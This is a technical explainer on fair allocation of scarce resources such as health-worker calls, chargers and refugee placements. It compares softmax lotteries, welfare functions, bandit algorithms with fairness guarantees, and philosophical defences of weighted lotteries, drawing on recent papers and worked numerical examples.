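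| Rule | Devi (2) | Esha and Farah (1), each | Gita (0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, c = 2 | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.014 | 1.76 |
| Softmax, c = 1.24 | 0.603 | 0.174 | 0.050 | 1.55 |
| Softmax, c = 2, mixed with ε = 0.2 | 0.671 | 0.134 | 0.061 | 1.61 |
| Softmax, c = 2, with a lower limit of 0.05 | 0.748 | 0.101 | 0.050 | 1.70 |
| Ranking with a minimum of 0.05 | 0.850 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 1.80 |

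Lowering c alone until Gita has a 5% chance reduces the expected value to 1.55. The mixture gives her more than a 5% chance and has an expected value of 1.61. The lower limit has an expected value of 1.70, and of all lotteries that give everyone at least a 5% chance, it has the highest total of expected value and entropy/c. Chen and colleagues' algorithm also takes this form when there is only one context. However, the lower limit gives everyone at the limit the same chance, even if their values differ, so it fails the stricter order criterion that the mixture passes.

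If Gita's chance were all that mattered, ranking with a minimum would be best, since it earns more than plain softmax at c = 2. But it gives Esha and Farah no more than Gita, and a tiny change in values could move most of the calls from one patient to another. Including softmax in the mixture is worth the lower earnings only if the planner also cares about the patients in the middle.

Under softmax, the odds between two patients depend only on the gap between their values. The mixture loses this property because the equal part makes up more of each patient's total chance when both have small softmax chances.

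With ten calls a week and 100 patients, the worker could reserve two calls for names drawn at random and fill the other eight by softmax from the remaining patients. Everyone would have at least a 2% chance of a call each week, but a patient at that minimum would still have a 36% chance of no call in 50 weeks. If the worker instead used the two reserved calls to go down the list in order, everyone would get at least one call every 50 weeks. The two patients whose turn it was would get a call that week even if others had much more to gain from it.

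## What happens if a welfare function sets the chances instead?

A *welfare function* combines everyone's expected benefit into a single score. A planner can choose the chances that maximise this score instead of fixing a softmax parameter or a minimum share. Depending on the function, the best lottery may favour the patients who gain most from a call, give everyone the same chance, or favour those who gain least. Softmax can produce only some of these lotteries.

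### Three families of welfare function

Let uᵢ be patient i's *expected utility*, the benefit she can expect before the draw. For n patients, *power-mean welfare* is

[(u₁^ρ + … + uₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ),

where the exponent ρ is at most 1. At ρ = 1 this is the plain mean. At ρ = 0, where the formula would divide by zero, its limit is the geometric mean, which economists call *Nash welfare*. As ρ falls towards −∞, the score approaches the utility of the worst-off patient. If two patients have utilities of 0.8 and 0.2, welfare is 0.50 at ρ = 1, 0.40 at ρ = 0, 0.32 at ρ = −1 and 0.20 at ρ = −∞.

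*Kolm welfare* is

−ln[(exp(−a·u₁) + … + exp(−a·uₙ)) / n] / a,

with a above zero. This is the mellowmax formula with a negative parameter, so it runs from the mean down to the minimum instead of up to the maximum. For the same two patients it is 0.46 at a = 1 and 0.33 at a = 5. *Gini welfare* sorts the patients from worst-off to best-off and adds up their utilities with weights that never increase along the list. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the two patients' score is 0.40.

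The families of welfare function differ in which inequalities count as equally bad. Under power-mean welfare only ratios matter, so a gap between 1 and 2 weeks of adherence is as serious as one between 10 and 20. Under Kolm welfare that gap is as serious as one between 10 and 11, because only differences matter. Gini welfare depends on the order in which people rank.

### From a welfare function to a lottery

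*Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) applies all three families to a fixed population that receives resources repeatedly. In each round, k identical resources go to n people, at most one each. Person i gets an average utility of μᵢ from a resource and zero without one, so if her chance of receiving one is pᵢ, her expected utility is μᵢpᵢ.

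These welfare functions use each person's expected utility before the draw. After the draw, everyone who missed out in that round has a utility of zero, so Nash welfare and the utility of the worst-off would both be zero under every policy. If the planner keeps the chances fixed, each person's expected utility also equals their long-run average utility.

For power-mean welfare the best chances have a simple formula. Take one resource and equal weights. The planner then maximises the sum of (μᵢpᵢ)^ρ/ρ, where dividing by ρ makes a larger sum better even when ρ is negative. A little more chance for person i adds to this sum at a rate of

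μᵢ^ρ × pᵢ^(ρ−1).

At the best lottery this rate is the same for everyone, because otherwise the planner could gain by moving some chance from one person to another. Solving for pᵢ shows that each chance is proportional to

μᵢ^(ρ/(1−ρ)).

When ρ is close to 1, the exponent is very large and the lottery is almost greedy. At ρ = 1/2 the exponent is 1, so chances are proportional to value, as in the linear version of merit-based exposure. At ρ = 0 the exponent is 0 and everyone has an equal chance, however unequal the values. This is because welfare is then the geometric mean of the expected utilities, which depends on their product. Doubling one person's μ doubles that product under every lottery, so it doesn't change which lottery is best. When ρ is negative, people who gain less from the resource get a better chance of it.

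With several resources, the formula can give someone a chance above 100%. To avoid this, Pardeshi and colleagues raise all the chances in proportion until one reaches 100%, fix that one, and continue with the rest. For example, if two resources are to go to people with values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and ρ = 1/2, exactly proportional chances would give the first person 133%. Under the adjusted method, the first person gets a resource for certain and the other two have a 50% chance each.

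### Which of these lotteries softmax can reproduce

Suppose one resource will go to one of two people whose average utilities are 0.8 and 0.4.

| Rule | First person's chance | Expected utilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 and 0 | 0.80 |
| Softmax, c = 2 | 0.69 | 0.55 and 0.12 | 0.68 |
| ρ = 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.53 and 0.13 | 0.67 |
| ρ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.60 |
| ρ = −1 | 0.41 | 0.33 and 0.23 | 0.57 |
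| ρ = −∞ | 0.33 | 0.27 and 0.27 | 0.53 |

Softmax with a positive c always gives the first person more than half the chances, so it can't match the rows below ρ = 0.

Because exp(c × ln μ) equals μ^c, the power-mean lottery is a softmax lottery over the logarithms of the values, with c = ρ/(1−ρ). Pardeshi and colleagues' program computes it that way. Values of c from zero upwards correspond to ρ between 0 and 1, and a negative ρ gives a c between −1 and 0. At c = −1 everyone has the same expected utility. Below −1, the people who gain least from the resource would have higher expected utility than everyone else.

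Ordinary softmax uses the values themselves, so its odds depend on their differences instead of their ratios. If a third person has a value of 0.2, the lottery for ρ = 1/2 gives odds of two to one between the first and second person and between the second and third, while softmax at c = 2 gives odds of 2.23 to one and 1.49 to one. Softmax also depends on the unit of reward, while the power-mean lottery doesn't. For the pair in the table, softmax at c = 2 gives the same chances as ρ = 0.54, but if the programme starts counting in half-weeks, the same c corresponds to ρ = 0.70.

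Negative exponents have a serious drawback when someone gains almost nothing. If the two values are 0.8 and 0.01, maximising the utility of the worst-off gives the second person 98.8% of the chances. Each person's expected benefit is then 0.0099. Equal chances would have given them 0.4 and 0.005, so the planner takes away nearly all of the first person's benefit to add 0.0049 to the second person's. A planner who finds that unacceptable, but still wants to help people who gain less, could choose a moderate exponent such as −1, though that still gives the second person 90% of the chances, which may be too many.

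### Learning the utilities

The planner usually has to estimate the values of μ. Pardeshi and colleagues' algorithm, SWF-UCB, first gives everyone the resource once. After that it repeats the following steps in each round:

1. For each person, calculate an upper confidence limit on μ from the results so far.
2. Find the chances that would maximise welfare if all the upper limits were the true values.
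3. Draw k people with exactly those chances, by a rounding method like the one in ProbFair.
4. Observe the utilities of the people who received the resource, and update their limits.

The planner can also calculate upper and lower limits on the best achievable welfare. Raising one person's utility never lowers welfare, so using everyone's upper utility limit in step 2 gives the upper limit on welfare, and using the lower utility limits gives the lower one. With probability 1 − δ, these limits all hold in every round, so a programme could keep testing until the lower welfare limit passes a target and then stop without invalidating this guarantee.

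Optimism makes ordinary bandit algorithms more likely to choose a person with little data, because her upper limit is high. When ρ is negative, that high limit lowers her chance instead, because it makes her look like someone who gains a lot. The proof still works because an error about someone matters only in proportion to her chance of being chosen.

Regret here is the total shortfall in welfare compared with the best fixed lottery. It grows at most in the order of

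n + √(nkT),

apart from logarithms and a factor for how sharply welfare responds to changes in utility. That factor is 1 for Kolm welfare. For power means, Pardeshi and colleagues put it at no more than the ratio of the largest utility to the smallest. Their proof actually needs the ratio of expected utilities, which is larger if anyone's chance is small.

The bound is looser than it looks. If utilities are at most 1 and all weights are equal, average welfare can't exceed k/n per round, so the bound is uninformative until T exceeds n³/k, which is 25,000 rounds for 50 people and five resources. Pardeshi and colleagues call the rate near-optimal because no algorithm can do better than √(nkT) when welfare is the total utility. But total utility is n times the average, so their general bound includes a factor of n when applied to the total, which leaves a gap of that size between the bound and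 the known limit.

In simulations with 50 people and up to 256,000 rounds, regret divided by √T stayed bounded for all three families. Regret was highest when there were enough resources for some people but not most. For the worst-off objective, it peaked at about 20 resources and then fell sharply, because nothing can raise the minimum further once the person with the lowest μ receives the resource every time. Under power-mean welfare, regret was close to zero at ρ = 0, because the planner can give out Nash chances without knowing anyone's μ.

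But those chances were not equal. The researchers gave each person 0.9 times the weight of the one before, so the first person counted about 175 times as much as the last. With Nash welfare, each person's chance is proportional to their weight, up to a maximum of 1. A planner who chooses weights to reflect vulnerability or priority is therefore effectively setting people's chances.

### Welfare in restless bandits

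The simple formula for the chances assumes that people get nothing without the resource, but in the call programme, patients adhere some of the time even without a call. Suppose Asha and Bina compete for one call a week, and each has a fixed chance of getting it, as in ProbFair. The table shows the best fixed lottery for three objectives.

| Objective | Asha's chance of each call | Asha adheres | Bina adheres | Total |
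|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean (ρ = 1) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Nash welfare (ρ = 0) | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Worst-off (ρ = −∞) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Under the Whittle ranking, Bina never got a call. If the planner cares only about the worst-off patient, Bina gets every call and Asha gets none.

*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applies the Nash and worst-off objectives to groups of patients. It describes a diabetes programme with a limited supply of blood-sugar monitors. One group improves quickly with a monitor, another improves more slowly, and a third improves without one. Maximising total reward neglects the slower group, but sharing the monitors equally wastes some on people who don't need them.

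The method divides the budget between the groups and then follows the Whittle ranking within each group. For the worst-off objective, it hands out the budget one unit at a time, always to the group with the lowest average reward. For Nash welfare, it gives each unit to the group whose total would rise by the largest proportion. Exact group values are too hard to compute, so the method uses upper bounds from Whittle's relaxation.

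In the paper's example, two groups share two units per round. With b units, the first group earns 2b + 1 and the second earns 4(b + 1). Maximising the total reward gives both units to the second group, for rewards of 1 and 12. Maximising the worse-off group's reward gives both to the first, for 5 and 4. Maximising Nash welfare gives each group one unit, for 3 and 8.

Nash welfare is biased towards small groups. Suppose groups of 5 and 20 identical patients benefit only from calls, and every call adds the same amount. The product of the two totals is highest when both groups get the same number of calls, so each patient in the small group gets four times as many as each patient in the large one. Dividing each total by the group's size doesn't help, because it multiplies every product by the same constant. Killian and colleagues instead add copies of patients until all the groups are the same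 size, solve that problem, and scale the budgets back. This relies on a conjecture about how group values grow, which their experiments support. It would be simpler to weight the logarithm of each group's total by the group's size, which treats groups of identical patients alike.

They ran their simulations for 20 rounds and measured inequality between group averages with the Gini index, which is 0 when all are equal. In a synthetic test with 100 patients and 20 interventions per round, the index under the worst-off objective was a twentieth of its value under the Whittle ranking, and under the corrected Nash objective it was a tenth, while total reward hardly fell. With 33 interventions, the worst-off objective lost more reward because it concentrated interventions on two groups that barely responded, which the Nash objective avoided. In a simulation of maternal health calls, both objectives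 made group outcomes two to four times more even and lost at most 15% of the reward. In a diabetes simulation with six groups defined by age and sex, the resulting policies were three times more even and kept 90% of the achievable gains.

These tests had enough interventions for 10% to 33% of patients per round. The ARMMAN programme can call only 0.5% of its mothers each week, and having so few calls makes it harder to even out group outcomes. The method also doesn't prevent starvation within a group. If Asha and Bina are in the same group, the Whittle ranking still gives Asha every call that the two compete for.

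*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) proposes a way to add a welfare function to existing Q-values without recalculating them. The method estimates how much welfare would rise if each possible action's Q-value were added to what the person has already received. Suppose Asha has adhered for 20 weeks and Bina for 5, and both have lapsed. With Nash welfare, a call to Asha would add ln(22.17/21.67) = 0.023 and a call to Bina would add ln(6.00/5.83) = 0.028, so Bina scores higher even though a call is worth three times as much to Asha.

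Unlike softmax, this method therefore takes past outcomes into account. It also includes a correction that discourages well-off people from taking resources others need. Kumar and Yeoh report that it outperformed strong alternatives in simulations of ridesharing, homelessness prevention and job allocation. But its Q-values come from a policy that maximises reward, so they can be inaccurate estimates of what will happen under the fairer policy.

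### When each round is a person

In a clinical trial, each round is a patient whose welfare matters. Let mₜ be patient t's expected reward, averaged over everything that might happen earlier in the trial. *Power-mean regret* is the best arm's average reward, μ*, minus the power mean of m₁ to m_T. It is ordinary average regret at ρ = 1 and the *Nash regret* that Barman and colleagues introduced at ρ = 0.

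In the earlier example, one trial gave 100 patients a drug with a 10% cure rate and the next 900 a drug with an 80% rate. It had lower average regret than a trial that gave everyone a drug with a 70% rate. But the geometric mean of the first trial's cure rates across patients is 0.65, so its Nash regret is 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the second.

For n arms with rewards between 0 and 1, Barman and colleagues' algorithm has a Nash regret of at most order √(n ln T / T). No algorithm can achieve a better rate than √(n/T) even for average regret, so protecting early patients hardly slows learning. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) addresses the harder question of the best rate when features describe the arms.

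Standard algorithms can fail on this measure because of a single patient. Barman and colleagues give an example with two arms, one with an average reward of 1 and the other with (2e)^(−T), which is almost zero. If the first patient is certain to get the bad arm and everyone else gets the good one, the geometric mean is 1/(2e), or about 0.18. The Nash regret is then about 0.82, even in a trial with a million patients. Trying the arms in random order fixes this, because the first patient's expected reward is then at least half the best possible.

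In 2025, Krishna and colleagues extended the idea to every exponent up to 1 in *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits*. Their guarantee requires every arm's average reward to exceed a threshold that shrinks as T^(−1/4). By the formula quoted in Sarkar and colleagues' 2025 paper, the threshold for ten arms stays above 1 until T passes 100 billion. Krishna and colleagues also assume that no reward exceeds 1, so their guarantee doesn't cover any ten-arm trial of realistic size.

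That 2025 paper removes the threshold with a method called Welfarist-UCB. It goes through all the arms in random order, again and again, until one of them is clearly better than zero and has enough data. Then it switches to the optimistic rule UCB. The arms' average rewards must not be negative, but individual rewards can be. For ρ between 0 and 1 the regret is again about √(n/T). For negative ρ the bound grows to

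n^((|ρ|+1)/2) / √T,

and it was unclear whether that increase was necessary.

Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, settle the question. Apart from constants and logarithms, the best possible regret for a fixed negative ρ is

σ × √(n^max(1, |ρ|) / T),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. Down to ρ = −1, fairness does not change the rate. Beyond that, the number of rounds needed grows rapidly. For ten arms, σ = 1 and a target regret of 0.1, the formula gives 1,000 patients at ρ = −1, 10,000 at ρ = −2 and 10 million at ρ = −5. The bound for Welfarist-UCB would require ten times as many in each case.

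### Why strong fairness slows learning

The lower bound comes from a problem in which one of the n arms has an average reward of μ, the others have zero, and the learner doesn't know which arm is the good one. If the learner picks the good arm with probability a, that patient's expected reward is μa. Measured relative to μ, the patient adds a^(−q) to the sum inside the power mean, where q = |ρ|. This term is n^q at the start, when a is 1/n, and falls to 1 once the learner always picks the good arm.

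Raising a from 1/n to 2/n takes on the order of σ²/μ² rounds. It requires on the order of 1/n units of information, and a round yields at most a × μ²/(2σ²) units on average, because results from a zero arm have the same distribution whichever other arm is the good one. Each of these rounds adds about n^q to the sum, for a total of about n^q × σ²/μ².

Suppose μ is σ√(n^q/T). The total is then about T, which is enough to raise the average by a constant amount whatever the learner does. The learner therefore loses a constant fraction of μ, so its regret is at least of order σ√(n^q/T). When q is below 1, the usual lower bound on average regret, √(n/T), is larger and applies instead.

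Uniform exploration falls short of this rate because it keeps a at 1/n until every arm has enough data. The matching algorithm, UCB-HARE, puts the arms in random order and tests the early ones much more often. For each whole number, starting from 1, it tests the arms whose positions divide that number: 1, then 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, then 1, 2 and 4, and so on. It therefore tests the arm in position r with a frequency proportional to 1/r.

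The algorithm pairs each test round with a safer round and tosses a coin to decide their order. The test round follows the testing schedule. The safer round uses the *anchor*, the arm with the highest lower confidence limit, provided that limit is above zero. If no arm qualifies yet, the algorithm repeats the test. Once there is an anchor and every arm has enough data, the algorithm switches to UCB.

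Once the first r arms have enough data, there is an r/n chance that the best arm is among them and that the anchor is nearly as good. Each patient's expected reward is then at least about (r/n) × μ*/4, a floor that rises with r. With ten arms and ρ = −2, the penalties from successive stages are proportional to 100, 25, 11 and so on, for a total of 155. Under uniform exploration, all ten stages would have a penalty of 100, for a total of 1,000.

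In simulations with 50 arms and a million rounds, UCB-HARE had lower regret than both earlier methods at ρ = −0.5, −2 and −20. Its regret also levelled off at very negative exponents, because the score then depends almost entirely on the worst-off patient. That patient is usually one of the first to arrive, and no algorithm can do much for them before there is any data.

All these results use expected rewards, which can hide unequal treatment within a single trial. Suppose two drugs cure 90% and 10% of patients. One doctor tosses a coin for each patient, and another tosses a coin once and gives everyone the same drug. Every patient's expected cure rate is 50% in both trials, so the Nash welfare is 0.5. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) proposes taking the geometric mean within each possible run of the trial, then averaging over the runs. The second doctor still scores 0.5,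 but in a long trial the first scores about 0.3, because about half the patients get a much worse drug than the others.

### A limit on the price of fairness

People may also arrive over time and compete for places that run out. En, Faenza and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Fair Online Resource Allocation*, with refugee resettlement as the main example. Families arrive in batches, and the planner assigns each one to a community with limited capacity. A planner who maximises employment may send one refugee to a city with many jobs and another with almost the same profile to a remote area, to keep a city place free for a better match later.

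Their remedy is a constraint instead of a welfare function. For any two people in the same batch,

γ × (difference in expected outcomes) ≤ distance between their profiles.

If two profiles are 0.1 apart and γ = 2, the two people's chances of finding work may differ by at most five percentage points. A larger γ makes the rule stricter. Softmax similarly limits the difference in two people's chances of being selected, but En and colleagues limit the difference in outcomes.

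They prove that for any γ of at least 1/2, the best fair allocation achieves at least a fraction c/γ of the best unrestricted allocation's value, where c is a constant. To prove this, they build a fair lottery by raising people's chances according to the unrestricted solution and adjusting whenever two people's chances are about to differ too much. The guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of people grows, whereas giving n people equal chances at a single resource can achieve as little as 1/n of the best value.

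The theorem places conditions on the distance measure, and some condition of this kind is necessary. If the measure treated two people with values of 1 and 0.01 as identical, they would need equal expected outcomes, so neither could expect more than 0.01.

The planner doesn't know who will arrive later, so the online algorithm learns a penalty for using each scarce resource. For every batch, it finds the fair lottery with the highest value after subtracting the current penalties for the resources used. Its total shortfall against the best fair allocation grows as √T. On survey data from refugees in Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia, it came close to the best allocation possible with full knowledge of the arrivals, while an algorithm without the fairness constraint treated a significant share of people unfairly by this standard. But the constraint applies only within a batch, so two people with identical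 profiles who arrive a week apart can still have very different prospects.

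## Do equal chances amount to equal treatment?

Equal chances treat people equally only until the draw. After that, who gets the calls depends on luck, the same number of calls helps some patients more than others, and a whole region or income group can still fall behind. A softmax lottery has these problems too, and because its chances are unequal, someone also has to justify the differences.

### How often luck leaves someone out

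If a patient has the same chance p of a call every week and the draws are independent, her chance of getting no call in T weeks is

(1 − p)^T.

At c = 1, Gita's chance of getting the one weekly call is 0.072, and her risk of going 100 weeks without one is about 0.05%. At c = 2, her weekly chance is 0.014 and the risk is 24%. A fivefold drop in her weekly chance therefore raises her risk of getting no calls in 100 weeks more than 400-fold.

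A planner can also choose an acceptable risk δ of a patient never being selected, then require p to be at least 1 − δ^(1/T). For a 1% risk over 100 weeks, the minimum p is 0.045, which limits c to about 1.3 for these four patients. Over 20 weeks, the minimum is 0.21, close to an equal share, and c can be no higher than 0.19.

A small risk for each patient can add up to a large risk for the programme. If a worker draws ten of 100 names at random to call each week for 50 weeks, each patient has only a 0.5% chance of getting no call, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one patient gets none.

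Some of this luck is avoidable. At c = 2, Gita can expect 1.4 calls in 100 weeks. The worker could make a deck of 100 cards and put each patient's name on as many cards as her expected number of calls, using a random draw to round any fractions. Gita's name would then be on one card or two. The worker shuffles the deck and turns over one card a week. Before the shuffle, Gita's chance in any given week is still 0.014, but she is now certain to get at least one call in the 100 weeks.

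The deck works only while the chances stay fixed, but in a restless bandit they change with the patients' states. Making a new deck every ten weeks would allow for updated chances, but Gita's risk of getting nothing in 100 weeks would go back up to 22%.

### The argument for weighted lotteries

The philosopher John Broome gave an influential defence of lotteries in his 1990 paper "Fairness". A person has a *claim* to a good if others owe it to her as a matter of fairness, for example because she needs or deserves it. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them without a lottery overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives both what Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction", a chance of the kidney in place of the kidney itself.

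Broome then extends the argument to unequal claims. If equal claims call for equal chances, it would be strange for a slightly weaker claim to bring no chance at all. So each person's chance should be proportional to the strength of her claim. This is a direct objection to ranking by index, under which Bina would get nothing even if her index were 0.28 and Asha's never fell below 0.29.

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) turn Broome's idea into two conditions for a lottery that draws names one at a time. Among the people still waiting, those with stronger claims must have a better chance, and everyone with a claim above zero must have some chance. Ranking fails both conditions, and an equal lottery fails the first. A softmax lottery over the strengths of the claims meets both at any finite c above zero. This includes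 c = 50, so the conditions, like Li and Varakantham's order criterion, do not rule out starvation in practice.

Broome's standard of proportional chances is stricter, and softmax doesn't generally meet it. Suppose the strength of a patient's claim to a kidney is her chance of surviving with it. If two patients' survival chances are 51% and 49%, a proportional lottery gives them 51% and 49% chances of getting the kidney, and softmax at c = 2 gives them almost exactly the same chances. If the survival chances are 99% and 1%, the proportional lottery gives the patient with the weaker claim a 1% chance, while softmax at c = 2 gives her 12%.

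Jain and colleagues also argue that a ranking treats small, uncertain differences between predictions as certain, and that the same errors can hurt the same people repeatedly. They report that over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's hiring software, so an applicant it underrates may be rejected by many of them. They measure this repeated exclusion with the *systemic exclusion rate*, the share of people who get nothing from any of several decision-makers. If each week of a call programme counts as a separate decision-maker, the rate is the share of patients who never get a call. In their simulations, proportional lotteries reduced the rate substantially for all five distributions of claims they tried.

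When predictions are poor, randomizing may reduce accuracy only slightly. Jain and colleagues tested this on records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland, 44% of whom stayed out of work for at least a year. Of the quarter selected for having the highest predicted risk, 63.3% stayed unemployed that long. Giving half of those places by lottery to people near the cutoff lowered that share by just 0.8 percentage points.

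Another method used 11 models, each trained on a different sample of the data. People whom every model put in the top quarter got a place outright, and everyone else's chance depended on how many models had put them there. With one type of model, this randomized about a third of the places and lost 0.2 points, while randomizing the same number of places near the cutoff lost 0.6 points.

These scores count how often the chosen people would have stayed unemployed without help. They don't measure how much the help would have achieved, which a call programme's index is meant to measure.

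### When the wrong person wins

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair. In his example, one patient will die without a medicine and another will lose a finger without it. If the second patient wins the draw, it's hard to see how having given the first patient good odds makes up for that patient's death.

Softmax at a low c is especially open to this objection. If two patients had survival chances of 99% and 1%, softmax at c = 2 would give the kidney to the patient with the 1% chance about one time in eight. Reducing that to one in 100 would require a c of about 4.7. The objection is weaker when the lottery runs again soon. A patient who isn't chosen for a call this week can be chosen next week, but one who loses the lottery for the only kidney may not survive until another draw.

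Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the strongest claims and randomizes only near the cutoff. With ten calls for 100 patients, the worker could call the top five and draw the other five from the next ten. When the strength of people's claims followed a bell curve and a quarter of the people could be selected, this design reduced the expected benefit by about two percentage points. It also cut systemic exclusion by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers.

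This may be a sensible design for job interviews, but it does little about starvation in a call programme. The other 85 patients have no chance of a call that week, and if nobody's value changes, the same 85 are excluded every week.

Another objection is that nobody can measure claims accurately enough to set the odds. Jain and colleagues reply that every method of allocation has to compare people somehow. This is true, but a weighted lottery requires measuring how much stronger one claim is than another, whereas a ranking requires only their order. Softmax also requires a value for c.

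Broome's theory also gives little guidance on how much benefit an allocation should produce. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that if all the candidates get the same amount of a good, fairness is perfect even if they get none. On this view, a health worker who called nobody would treat patients with equal claims perfectly fairly. So even someone who accepts Broome's account has to weigh fairness against the benefit of the calls.

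### Explaining the draw to the people who lose

Lotteries can also be unpopular. Brighton and Hove, in England, faced considerable public outcry when it used one to allocate school places. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, defends the practice. If several children have equal claims to a place, merit cannot decide between them, and a lottery keeps out unjust influences, such as wealth in an auction. Saunders also sees a reason to prefer a deliberate draw to a "natural" lottery that might be biased. For example, calling patients in the order they enrolled could favour those who live near a clinic, even though the order may look neutral.

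This defence relies on equal claims, so it supports c = 0 much better than it supports softmax. A parent who loses an equal draw can at least check that every child had the same chance. Under softmax, explaining to a losing patient why her chance was 7% when someone else's was 53% involves everyone's predicted values and the choice of c.

Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Fairness in Bandits with Biased Feedback*, cite research suggesting that people's understanding of fairness definitions varies widely, partly with education. They warn that the people a rule affects most may understand it least.

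A programme may also owe something to a person who keeps losing. On Broome's account, a person's claim to a good remains when someone else receives it, but under softmax, waiting doesn't improve a patient's chance.

### Equal service with unequal results

Even without bad luck, a lottery can leave people in very different positions. Suppose Asha, Bina and Chitra share one call a week, and each has a one-third chance of getting it.

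| | Adherence with no calls | With a one-third chance each week | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 40% | 56% | 16 points |
| Bina | 20% | 27% | 7 points |
| Chitra | 11% | 19% | 8 points |

Equal chances widen the gap between Asha and the others. The worker also can't make all three equal with one call a week, because Bina would need a call every week to reach the 40% that Asha reaches without any, and Chitra would need a call in 76% of weeks.

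Sharma and Meshram study this difference between service and results at their charging station. In their model, class A drivers need little charge and aren't in a hurry, while class B drivers need a lot and have little time. *Input fairness* guarantees each class a minimum amount of charging. *Outcome fairness* guarantees that, in the long run, at least a target share of each class's cars finish charging before they leave.

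In the main simulation, 30% of arriving cars belong to class B, and the input-fair rule reserves 30% of the chargers for them. But class B accounts for about half of the total demand, because a class B car needs 9.5 units of charge on average and a class A car needs 4. Under this rule, a class A car is about 2.4 times as likely to finish charging if both classes are short of chargers and no charging goes to waste.

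The outcome-fair rule keeps a *virtual queue* for each class. It records the class's deficit much like the debts used to guarantee long-run minimum shares, but counts finished cars instead of selections. After every round,

new deficit = old deficit + α × (target × arrivals − completions),

and the deficit never drops below zero. The step size α sets how quickly it responds. The rule adds the class's deficit to the Whittle index of each of its cars that can still finish in time, and then serves the cars with the highest totals. If class B has a target of 50% and ten of its cars arrive while only three finish, its deficit grows by 2α.

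The simulation had 50 parking bays, between 5 and 30 chargers, and 5,000 rounds. With a target of 50% for class B, the outcome-fair rule consistently completed more class B cars than the input-fair rule did.

The deficit probably works mainly as a tie-breaker here. With a constant electricity price, every car with time to spare has the same index, 0.8, so even a tiny deficit moves class B ahead of class A among those cars. A car with no time to spare has an index above 2. Since α was only 0.00005, the deficit could hardly have grown past 0.3 in 5,000 rounds, too little to close the gap.

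The rule also keeps the original index for cars that can no longer finish charging in time. Such a car gets no bonus for its class, but it can still rank above one with time to spare, because the station incurs a penalty for every unit of charge it fails to deliver. Charging it first may reduce the penalty without helping any driver leave with a full battery.

In a second simulation, with 80 bays, class A was worth more to the station. Each unit of charging earned 2.2 from class A and 0.9 from class B, before electricity costs, and finishing a car earned a bonus of 7 for class A and 1.5 for class B. Outcome fairness raised class B's completion rate but reduced profit. The loss was largest with 20 to 25 chargers and disappeared at 50, when there was enough capacity for everyone.

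One example that Sharma and Meshram use to show bias in the ordinary Whittle rule is flawed because it gives class B cars workloads of at least 7 and deadlines of at most 5, so no rule could finish charging any of them. The later simulations avoid this by always setting deadlines longer than the time needed to charge.

An outcome target for a class also doesn't protect every driver in it. The station could meet a 50% target by finishing the easier half of the class B cars and always failing the rest.

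### Fairness between groups

Applying the same rule to every individual can still give one group much less. Suppose 60 patients live in a city, where a call is worth 1, and 40 live in villages, where it is worth 0.5 because the phone connection is worse. With one call a week and c = 2, softmax gives each city patient 2.7 times the chance of each village patient. These chances satisfy every version of the order criterion, but the villages get only 20% of the calls despite having 40% of the patients.

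Singh, Tambe and Taneja (2024), in *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, measure this kind of imbalance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, comparing the selected patients with the whole population. In the example above, the measure is

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.09.

The divergence would be zero if the villages got 40% of the calls. Researchers add a penalty based on this divergence to the optimization of a "soft" Whittle index. Initial results on a maternal-health dataset suggested that the penalty could make selection fairer while keeping the quality of the solution. Because the test used existing data, it doesn't show how mothers would respond to a different set of calls.

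The measure would still be zero if the same few village patients got all of the villages' calls. It also assumes that a group's share of the population is its fair share of the calls, which isn't obvious if one group has much greater need.

Sometimes it isn't even clear what to equalize. *Learning to be fair* (2024) gives the example of a programme that pays for rides to court. If one group lives farther away, spending equal amounts on each group means providing fewer rides in total. Suppose the budget is $1,000 and a ride costs $10 for one group and $20 for the other. Equal spending provides 50 rides for the first group and 25 for the second. Providing equal numbers of rides would give each group about 33, but would mean spending twice as much on the second group.

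A restless-bandit planner usually has to predict each person's transition probabilities from data, and these predictions can make the allocation less fair. Ordinary training aims only for accurate predictions, which are then used to allocate the budget. *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits* (Verma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that instead trains the prediction model on the quality of the resulting allocation, including how fairly it divides the budget between groups. On synthetic data and large real-world datasets, this greatly improved equity with little loss of total benefit.

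None of this helps if the measured rewards are biased against a group. Schumann and colleagues assume that two groups are equally good on average and that any difference in their measured rewards is bias. In their example, a lender first sees only the down payments, which may be biased by gender even if the final repayments, years later, are not.

The algorithm estimates each arm's reward and each group's average reward from the arms' features. For each arm in the disadvantaged group, it subtracts that group's average from the arm's estimated reward and adds the other group's average. In round t, it picks an arm at random with probability 1/t^(1/3), and otherwise picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. This adds up to about 15,000 random choices in a million rounds. Its regret over T rounds, measured against the unbiased rewards, grows as T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

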